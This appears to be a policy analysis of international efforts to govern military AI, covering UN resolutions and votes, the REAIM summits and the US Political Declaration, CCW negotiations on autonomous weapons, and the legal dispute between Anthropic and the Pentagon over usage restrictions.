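A vote on autonomous weapons was a tougher test of that position because the text called for negotiations rather than an exchange of views. In October 2026, 163 states voted for it. China was one of nine that abstained, according to Thanh Niên's *LHQ tranh luận về 'rô bốt sát thủ'*, while the United States and Russia voted against. China thus supports discussions but withholds its support when a text points towards obligations.

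China gives up very little by voting yes. The vote lets it contrast itself with the United States in front of developing countries whose support it wants, and argue against American controls on technology exports in a forum where it has many allies. The Chinese text that passed in December 2026 deals with cooperation on the peaceful uses of technology in the context of international security, and China's foreign ministry interpreted the result as a rejection of "barriers" in science and technology. The ministry is not a neutral judge of what the other states meant, but its statement shows what China hopes to gain from such votes.

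China may still be sincere about limits. If it believes it is behind, it has a good reason to want restraints that would also bind the leader. It might also share the fear of accidental war. The structured dialogue could provide better evidence than the votes have. A state that wants limits should be willing to describe how it tests its systems or how its commanders review a machine's recommendations, and either disclosure would be harder for China than voting for a resolution.

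### What smaller states want and what they can manage

Most governments see military AI as something other countries will use, perhaps against them. In the October 2026 debate, Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets and warned that, without human control, AI could worsen existing problems. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, both insisted on human control.

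Many states also want access to knowledge. Resolution 79/239 calls on states to help developing countries by sharing good practices and lessons learned on a voluntary basis. According to its *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* (2025), UNODA held a webinar on such cooperation in March 2025, as part of a series meant to give states a neutral place to talk with researchers and companies. But some of the countries with the most to teach, including the United States and Israel, voted against the 2025 text.

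A defence ministry that buys a drone with targeting software needs people who can ask how the maker tested it and whether the test conditions resembled local ones. Without them, the ministry has to rely on the seller's claims. Training such people would do some good even if states never agreed on any rules, which makes it one of the more promising tasks for the structured dialogue.

Some states also have too few diplomats to take part fully. A country with a handful of diplomats in Geneva cannot send a specialist to the CCW, the military AI meetings and the civilian talks on AI while keeping up its usual work on trade or refugees. The First Committee alone heard 471 speeches in its thematic debates in 2025. The 162 states that sent the secretary-general no views that year may still care about the issue, since many speak through groups such as the Non-Aligned Movement. But a group statement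 has to suit all its members, so it tends to stay general.

Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, count the UN exchanges as a new forum alongside the existing ones. A large foreign ministry can press a point in whichever forum has the rules that suit it best, while a small one may have to choose which forums to skip. The UN's cash shortage, which Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* discusses alongside the 2025 votes, makes this worse because each new mandate needs staff, rooms and interpreters. The sponsors therefore have a practical reason to keep the dialogue short and let delegates take part remotely, even if diplomats bargain best informally and in person.

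Smaller states can still have influence when they work together. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a great military power, proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons before the CCW conference in November 2026. They failed to get the mandate they wanted, but their proposal forced larger states to defend their opposition in public.

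### The Security Council

In theory, the Security Council is the strongest forum for rules on military AI because it can make binding decisions, but each of the three main competitors can veto them.

Britain convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI and preferred an expert debate on specialised platforms, which it said could take several years. It took this position more than a year before voting against the first General Assembly text on military AI, so its preference for slower forums was not a reaction to the Dutch and South Korean draft.

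The American position has changed much more. In December 2024, under the Biden administration, the United States convened a Security Council meeting on AI. When South Korea held another in September 2025, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI. At the same meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

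The debates at least make governments state their positions at a high level, so outsiders can see that the American position changed with the president rather than with the technology. The Council could also respond to a particular incident, such as an attack that one state blames on another's faulty software, but a permanent member could veto any action if it were responsible.

On 24 November 2026, Guterres called for urgent negotiations on a binding agreement, according to *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons* (Deeb, 2026). He leaves office at the end of the year, and his successor may put less effort into the subject or think quiet work with the major powers would achieve more.

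### Why the UN treats civilian AI separately

The three main competitors, the United States, China and Russia, have all excluded military uses from their own resolutions on AI, as the UN has from its scientific panel and Global Dialogue. A US resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 covered only the non-military domain, as did a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI that July and a Russian one in November 2026.

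Russia's text is called "Support for the functioning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance". The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the text, and China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The United States and the European Union objected. The plenary was due to consider the text in December.

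Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, reports that the text opposes AI monopolies and calls for wider access for developing countries. This fits Russia's interests closely, since Russia is weak in commercial AI and would benefit from wider access. Russia also uses AI heavily in war and would be hurt by limits on military uses. Because the text excludes those uses, Russia can ask for wider access without discussing such limits.

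The Russian text passed with 79 votes because abstentions do not count. Those votes came from 41% of UN members, whereas 89% had supported the Dutch and South Korean text in committee. The gap suggests that many states that dislike American dominance of AI did not want Russia to speak for them on the issue.

If the UN did not separate civilian from military AI, the scientific panel might have to assess targeting systems, and governments would fight over its membership or refuse to give it information. States agreed on the panel's terms without a vote in August 2025, and they probably could not have done so if its work had included weapons.

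Because the UN discusses civilian and military AI separately, nobody has the job of applying civilian findings to military use. If the panel concluded that language models become less reliable when users put them under time pressure, that would matter to an army whose officers query such models during a crisis. But the panel could not say so, and the states in the military talks have no scientific body of their own. A modest remedy would be to let the structured dialogue invite scientists to explain published work on general-purpose models. This would not change the panel's mandate or require any government to reveal a secret system.

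### A research centre that all five nuclear powers fund

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer of 2026. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). The United States and Russia are helping to fund this UN work on military AI after voting against the General Assembly's work on the subject. Geiss did not say how much each country had given, and a small grant is an inexpensive way to monitor a project.

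Even so, the combination suggests that the two governments object less to discussion than to a process that other states could push towards making rules. A research institute cannot adopt a resolution, and its funders can stop paying if they dislike the results, which gives them more influence over it than they have over a majority in the Assembly.

In October 2026, the centre announced a forum for people from every relevant sector, though Geiss was vague about what it would do. The centre has a more specific plan for industry. It is consulting defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors on voluntary guidelines, because design decisions largely determine whether a system is predictable and whether an army can use it lawfully. Intergovernmental meetings have trouble reaching these people. For example, few diplomats know how Maven displays uncertainty to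 an officer, but its developers do.

Voluntary guidelines are limited because a company that refuses to build something may lose the contract to a competitor, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. Guidelines are more likely to work for things that customers also want, such as clear records of how a developer tested its product. UNIDIR is also studying how armed groups misuse AI. Rival governments may find it easier to cooperate on this subject because they have a common enemy.

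### A working group by majority or by consensus

If the structured dialogue goes well, its supporters may next propose an open-ended working group. The Assembly could create one by majority vote over American and Russian objections. Choosing how the group would make decisions is harder. The Assembly's rules allow votes, but the founding resolution can require consensus, and disarmament groups usually aim for it.

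Earlier talks at the UN show what each rule tends to produce.

| Talks | Rule | Result | Main military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2016–2017 | Majority | Treaty adopted by 122 votes to 1 | No nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2012–2013 | Consensus, then a vote in the Assembly | Treaty adopted by 154 votes to 3 | China joined in 2020; the United States signed but never ratified; Russia stayed out |
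| Cyber security, 2019–2025 | Consensus | Voluntary norms and a permanent forum | All took part |
| Threats in space, 2022–2023 | Consensus | No agreed report | All took part, and Russia blocked agreement |

Consensus is hard to reach among 193 members. If each state independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, the text would pass only 14% of the time. In practice, states' decisions are not independent, because few want to object alone and most opposition comes from the same small group. But a state willing to object alone can still block consensus. At the CCW conference in November 2026, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings before delegates had settled the substance, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

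Majority voting removes that power but may also drive away the states that matter most. The nuclear ban treaty is the usual cautionary example. Its supporters wanted to stigmatise nuclear weapons and may have had some success with public opinion and investors, but the treaty has not eliminated any warheads. The Netherlands, a sponsor of the military AI texts, cast the only vote against adopting the treaty. A treaty on military AI without the United States, China and Russia would not limit the competition between them.

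The comparison is less discouraging for a working group that does not try to write a treaty. States could agree by majority on what a legal review of a decision-support system should cover, or on what a buyer should ask a supplier. This guidance would help the 171 states that voted for the 2026 text even if the United States ignored it. Companies that sell to many of those states would also have reason to follow it.

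Inspections, notification of exercises and limits on particular systems do little unless rivals accept them, so they require consensus among the states concerned. A body of 193 states is probably too large to negotiate them.

There is little reason to think that a veto would bring the United States back under the present administration, since it did not attend the 2026 meeting in Geneva even though that meeting could not adopt anything. This weakens the usual argument for consensus, which is that it keeps reluctant states participating. Consensus would then mainly strengthen Russia. It might also help to keep China involved, which has some value, but China has so far taken part in a process that the Assembly created by majority vote.

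The Arms Trade Treaty suggests a compromise between requiring consensus and voting. Its negotiators sought consensus until Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text in March 2013. Its supporters then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days. China abstained but joined the treaty seven years later. A working group on military AI could likewise seek consensus for a fixed period and then vote. The deadline would give objectors a reason to bargain, since they could no longer get their way by waiting, but supporters would have less reason to compromise as the vote approached.

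## Voluntary principles outside the United Nations

Two voluntary texts on military AI came out of the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023: the summit's own Call to Action and the US-led Political Declaration. Neither adds legal duties, so their value depends on what armed forces do after their governments endorse them.

### How an endorsement is meant to become practice

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains the American declaration measure by measure. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. A government that endorses it makes its support public, and its armed forces then turn the ten measures into their own rules. The government also publishes "appropriate information" about how it has done this and meets other endorsers to compare methods.

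Under one measure, people who use or approve AI systems should understand them well enough to avoid automation bias. To meet it, a defence ministry would have to design a training course, decide who must pass the course before using a system like Maven, and stop commanders from skipping it when they are short of time. Other measures cover legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The measures apply to all military AI, including payroll and promotion software, with tougher testing where a failure would do more harm.

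The Declaration's weak point is verification. A state's own defence staff should be able to audit how its systems were built, but Steene and Jenks stress that the Declaration does not require access for anyone else. Each government also decides what information is appropriate to publish. Outsiders can therefore see that a state has endorsed the training measure, but they usually cannot tell whether it has trained anyone.

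### The four texts compared

The REAIM summits have produced three texts so far: REAIM (2023) from The Hague, REAIM (2024) from Seoul and REAIM (2026) from A Coruña in Spain.

| Text | Some operative words | Notable content |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsing states will "implement these measures" | Ten measures, including testing across a system's whole life |
| The Hague, 2023 | "We invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles" | Mostly a list of concerns and topics for research |
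| Seoul, 2024 | "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines" | Legal reviews, data governance and human control of nuclear weapons |
| A Coruña, 2026 | "Maintain audit trails and documentation across the life cycle" | National steps on training, testing, incident reports and investigations |

The REAIM texts have become more specific, but not much more demanding. Under the A Coruña text, governments and others are only invited to take the listed steps, "as applicable". Some steps are also weakly worded, such as "Consider risk assessments", and the text drops Seoul's clause on nuclear weapons. The Political Declaration is arguably the firmest of the four, because its endorsers say they will carry out the measures.

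All four texts keep people responsible for what AI does, but they don't require a person to approve every shot. According to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said at A Coruña that requiring a human to trigger a weapon was outdated even for conventional weapons. He wants rules that define responsibility along the whole chain of command. This approach is more realistic for modern air defences, but it makes blame harder to assign when an analyst, a programmer and a commander have each contributed to a mistake.

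The A Coruña text also promotes the main idea of *Responsible by Design*, the report of the Dutch-backed expert commission. The report argues that armed forces and developers should think about responsible use from the first planning stage, instead of checking a finished product. For example, a developer could decide early that a targeting screen will always show the age of the intelligence behind each target. Adding this later might mean rebuilding the database. The governments only "take note" of the report itself, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without endorsing it.

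### Why support fell

More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed the Hague text, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. A month later, GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) put the number at 57. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the Seoul text, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*.

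In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a joint declaration on military AI use, and the United States and China did not, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, which relays a Reuters report. Support has recovered a little since then. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, but it does not include the United States, China, India, Israel or Poland.

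Several participants told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, blamed a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments see the need for responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

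Of the three explanations for the vote, Brekelmans's is the least convincing. A state that feared falling behind could have signed a voluntary text and ignored it, and Ukraine signed while at war. The refusals make more sense if governments expected allies or critics at home to hold them to their signatures. That would fit Afina's point and suggest that the texts have at least some effect. Transatlantic tension could explain why some governments waited and signed later.

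Lack of interest in military AI is an unlikely cause, since 167 states had voted for the UN resolution on it two months earlier, although a vote for more talks does not require a defence ministry to do anything.

In June 2026 Kenya announced that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, although some observers had expected the A Coruña summit to be the last. Vestner and Cleobury suggest that the organisers could give developing countries better access to the companies that build the technology. They also note that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI, so an American return is at least possible.

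### Whether principles change conduct

The United States has the best-documented national rules, but many of them predate the Declaration, so they are poor evidence that it changed anything. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to an existing Pentagon principle. They illustrate the measure on senior oversight with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

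The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, three weeks before the United States unveiled the Declaration. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. The Declaration therefore mostly offered American practice to other countries. This could still help a defence ministry with no rules of its own. The best evidence of the Declaration's value would be a ministry that wrote its first testing rules because it had endorsed the text.

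The Declaration created a way to share practice for a while. By March 2024 it had 54 endorsers, and they planned three working groups at a meeting hosted by the US State Department, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Vestner and Cleobury report that the United States has since suspended its work on the Declaration. The process relied on one government to convene it, and that government had no obligation to continue.

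American policy has also moved away from the spirit of the Declaration. Defense One (2026) reported that Hegseth's January 2026 strategy has a section on "responsible AI" subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'" and requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Under the Declaration, military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses". The two are compatible if the Pentagon buys a model for any lawful purpose and then tests and approves it for particular jobs, though the supplier can no longer insist on this testing and approval.

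Directive 3000.09 may change too. The 2023 version requires commanders and operators to use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it contains no specific testing protocols for AI. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. These reviews could keep the directive current as the technology changes, or they could gradually loosen it. Some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wants to weaken safety protocols.

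Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a first step in Congress. If the rules became law, they would be harder to undo, because neither the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board nor a new defence secretary could waive them.

The strike on the school in Minab is a more direct test of conduct. If some staff did expect Maven to flag outdated intelligence, as officials told Bloomberg, they did not understand the limits of their system. The Declaration's measure on training, which the United States had written three years earlier, is meant to prevent such misunderstandings. One failure can't show that the principles never help, but it shows that endorsing them is weak evidence of how a headquarters will act under pressure.

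### When a supplier sets the limits

Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its language model by contract. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

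In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

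The government mainly argues that it, not its suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that a company cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

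This is a strong argument about accountability, since voters can replace a president but not a company's executives. It does not address Anthropic's point about reliability, because a model can be bad at a legal use. The Pentagon could respond to that point by publishing test results, or at least by having someone outside the programme confirm that tests took place.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth escalated the contract dispute by giving Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced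 the supply chain risk designation.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court objected to the punishment but not to the loss of the contract, because it accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

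On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second law is broader. The definition at issue in the California case requires an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

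Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

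Even if Anthropic wins its case, the Pentagon can still buy from companies that accept its terms. Anthropic could also afford to refuse those terms. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen to more than $900 billion since the ban. A small company with one military customer could not take the same risk.

### Guidelines for industry

According to Ermert, UN representatives at A Coruña gave the go-ahead for a catalogue of voluntary measures for companies that supply military AI. UNIDIR's consultations with industry concern such guidelines. The A Coruña text also invites companies to work on how people interact with AI systems and calls on future REAIM hosts to help turn the principles into practical guidance.

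The Washington ruling makes this harder in the United States. A guideline to build limits into models could lead an American supplier to do what the court called manipulation. According to National Law Review, the court's reasoning could even cover a company that updates its software or can cut off a customer for not paying. Guidance on documentation, test records and screen design would probably avoid this problem, because it does not restrict what a system can do.

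Shared records of failures are another option. The Dutch-backed commission favoured databases of systems' possible risks and side effects, and some participants at A Coruña hoped for a database of incidents involving military AI. Armed forces will be reluctant to tell rivals how their targeting software fails, but they might disclose errors in maintenance or translation software, which could teach a supplier a good deal.

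### Empty, exclusive or early

Human rights experts complained in 2023 that the Hague text was not binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones. RSIS (2023), a Singaporean school of international studies, thought that merely inviting states to write national strategies might be too weak, and suggested that the countries behind the text should have produced roadmaps that others could track.

The A Coruña text makes such tracking a little easier by encouraging each state to name an official, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate its work. The Nairobi organisers could ask each of the 45 endorsers to publish its official's name and one of its testing rules. This would take very little effort and would show which governments had done neither. But it might also deter new endorsers, since more specific commitments already seem to have reduced support for REAIM.

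Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine, calls REAIM a "destructive" attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on others. The word "impose" is hard to justify because countries are free to ignore the text. The charge of narrowness is stronger, because about two-thirds of the A Coruña endorsers are European and only four are African. Vestner and Cleobury expect the sponsors to reply that REAIM includes companies and researchers and complements any universal process at the UN.

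Defenders of voluntary texts also argue that such texts build practice that treaties can later adopt. Steene and Jenks call the Declaration a first step towards strong international norms. The General Assembly has already taken up some of the language. The Seoul text applied international law to the entire life cycle of military AI, and resolution 79/239 affirmed the same idea three months later, though the resolution is not binding either.

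Nuclear safety offers a better precedent. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on warning other countries about a release of radioactive material. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, states used them as a basis for a binding convention adopted that September. The guidelines had not made the Soviet Union warn its neighbours promptly, but they let negotiators work quickly once governments wanted a treaty. However, no state gained a military advantage from hiding a reactor accident. Voluntary principles on military AI are therefore more likely to lead to binding rules on reporting accidents than to limits on targeting.

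## Negotiations on autonomous weapons

Most states want binding limits on autonomous weapon systems, one kind of military AI, and have sought them mainly under the CCW. Talks there began in 2014. In 2023, the treaty's members told their expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group's task was to draft the content of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. It met for 30 days over three years and worked from a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

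Any of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision, so the states with the most bargaining power are those that would be content with no agreement. These are mostly states that develop autonomous weapons. Although they compete with each other, they often want the same text deleted from drafts.

### Ban some weapons and regulate the rest

The rolling text takes a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians. The second would allow all other autonomous weapons but regulate them.

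The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, described the July 2026 draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One clause would ban the use of a weapon if its user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires. Others would make states test weapons in realistic and varied conditions and check that the weapons identify and select targets predictably.

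It is unclear what the first tier adds, since it is already illegal to use a weapon that cannot comply with the law. Russia concludes that no new rules are necessary. The ICRC wants the ban to go further than existing law. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because the use of other objects can change. A bus carrying troops in the morning may be a lawful target, but by the afternoon it could be full of civilians. Earlier drafts contained this second restriction, but the July draft did not.

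Even a text that only restated existing law would have some value, because governments disagree about how that law applies to autonomous weapons. Austria has warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

### What the disputed words would cover

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. If it carries a camera and a radio receiver, its crew can steer it by video, or give it a search area and a time limit and let it choose what to attack. A few words in the definition of an autonomous weapon would determine whether an agreement applies to such a drone.

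Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which is in the title and mandate of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts. Most states wanted to delete it because whether a weapon kills anyone depends on how people use it. As a compromise, the group's *Rolling Text* (2025) keeps the word but adds that a weapon still counts if someone can use it merely to damage objects or cause injury, which removes most of the loophole the word would create.

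States also disagreed about whether a weapon must "identify" targets, as well as select and engage them, to meet the definition. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three functions included. They argued that a weapon has to identify a target before it can select one, and that without the word the talks might cover ordinary guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand, Panama and Switzerland replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so the extra word could only narrow the definition. The December 2025 draft kept "identify" but did not exempt a weapon just because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

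According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said on the last day of talks in September 2026 that he understood the definition to cover whatever a system "is capable of", regardless of what its makers designed it for. The table shows how each wording would apply to the munition.

| Wording | Covered | A state could argue that this falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| "Lethal", with no clarification | A munition that attacks tanks with crews inside | A munition that attacks only unmanned radars |
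| "Lethal", with the clarification | Both of these | Neither, on this ground |
| "Select and engage" | A munition that dives at the first radar signal matching a profile its crew loaded | A munition that can only hit a target its crew has picked |
| "Identify, select and engage", with no clarification | A munition that recognises a tank with its own camera | The radar-seeking munition, because its crew supplied the profile |
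| The chair's reading | A munition that can hunt for any tank in a valley, even if its crew usually steers it | A munition that can attack only a particular formation its crew has chosen |

The third dispute was over what people must do once a weapon counts as autonomous. In den Bosch proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and most states accepted the phrase. Limiting the munition to a small search area and one hour might be enough control when it flies over an empty desert, but over a town the crew might have to watch the video and approve the dive.

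Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think existing law already implies a duty to keep weapons under human control. The United States sees human control and judgment as useful guidance on complying with the law, but not as legal requirements. Under the first view, a commander who lets a munition choose its targets freely over a town breaks the law even if it happens to hit a tank, while under the second the commander would be judged only by the older rules on distinguishing civilians and taking precautions. India and Israel worried that the wording on control and judgment might apply at every stage from design to use.

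### What the expert group adopted in September 2026

On 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch presented a shorter draft. He had removed one paragraph, as he explained in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" in it because the word sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Armenia would have liked the text to address the transfer of autonomous weapons to other countries.

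American and Russian delegates then spent about 15 hours on amendments. RBC-Ukraine reported that they removed a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The two governments were backing opposite sides in several disputes at the time, but neither wanted that obligation. Under the requirement, a person would have had to check the loitering munition's video and confirm that the target was a tank.

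The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that the text includes a definition, prohibitions and regulations based on existing law, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on accountability. He called it "a monumental result". Austria called it "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

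A state can join a consensus while conceding little, as Türkiye did. Before the adoption, it stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant human control of a weapon. It added that the text should not become the basis for a treaty or be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

### Two years to "elaborate" an instrument

The Review Conference, which CCW members hold every five years, met from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted a treaty within a year. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia disputed procedure for much of the week, so the conference never reviewed how members were carrying out the CCW's existing rules.

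At about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, and a binding protocol is one option, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

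The new mandate is a modest advance, because the group can now draft an instrument rather than a set of elements for one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open". The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

The dispute over the verb may have mattered less than it seemed, because any member could have blocked the final text even under a mandate to "negotiate". The stronger word would have made a treaty politically harder to block, since a government that has agreed to negotiate one has more to explain if it then prevents it.

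### Where the governments stand

Russia's position is the firmest. At the September preparatory meeting, it said that autonomous weapons had major advantages for complying with the law. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled the November talks and negotiated in bad faith, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept.

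The United States also opposes binding rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Because decisions require consensus, a government with similar objections can appear flexible while another takes the blame for blocking agreement. In Geneva, the American delegation said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons when they met at an Asia-Pacific summit, but it would not accept a treaty requiring such control.

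Israel also opposes binding rules. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have most often used the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the four governments' voting records and public statements mostly support this claim.

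China's position is less clear. RBC-Ukraine lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one, yet it abstained when the First Committee voted on negotiations in October. At the September meeting, it asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. As long as Russia and the United States block a treaty, China can speak in favour of one without having to accept any limits.

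On the other side, more than 100 states pressed for new law in November. Over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, including 66 CCW members, just over half of the membership, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. But some of the states that want negotiations do not want a treaty. France and Germany joined a 2025 statement by 42 states that called for a move towards negotiations and left the legal form open. In November 2026, both favoured a non-binding agreement, as did Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. Campaigners mostly blame Russia and the United States for the result, but many of the other significant military powers would have resisted a treaty even if those two had not taken part.

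### Going around the consensus rule

The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote. In December 2025, it adopted resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had supported the previous year's text, and Israel had abstained on it. The resolution asked CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". Its successor, which the First Committee approved in October 2026 with 163 votes in favour, calls on states to negotiate an instrument.

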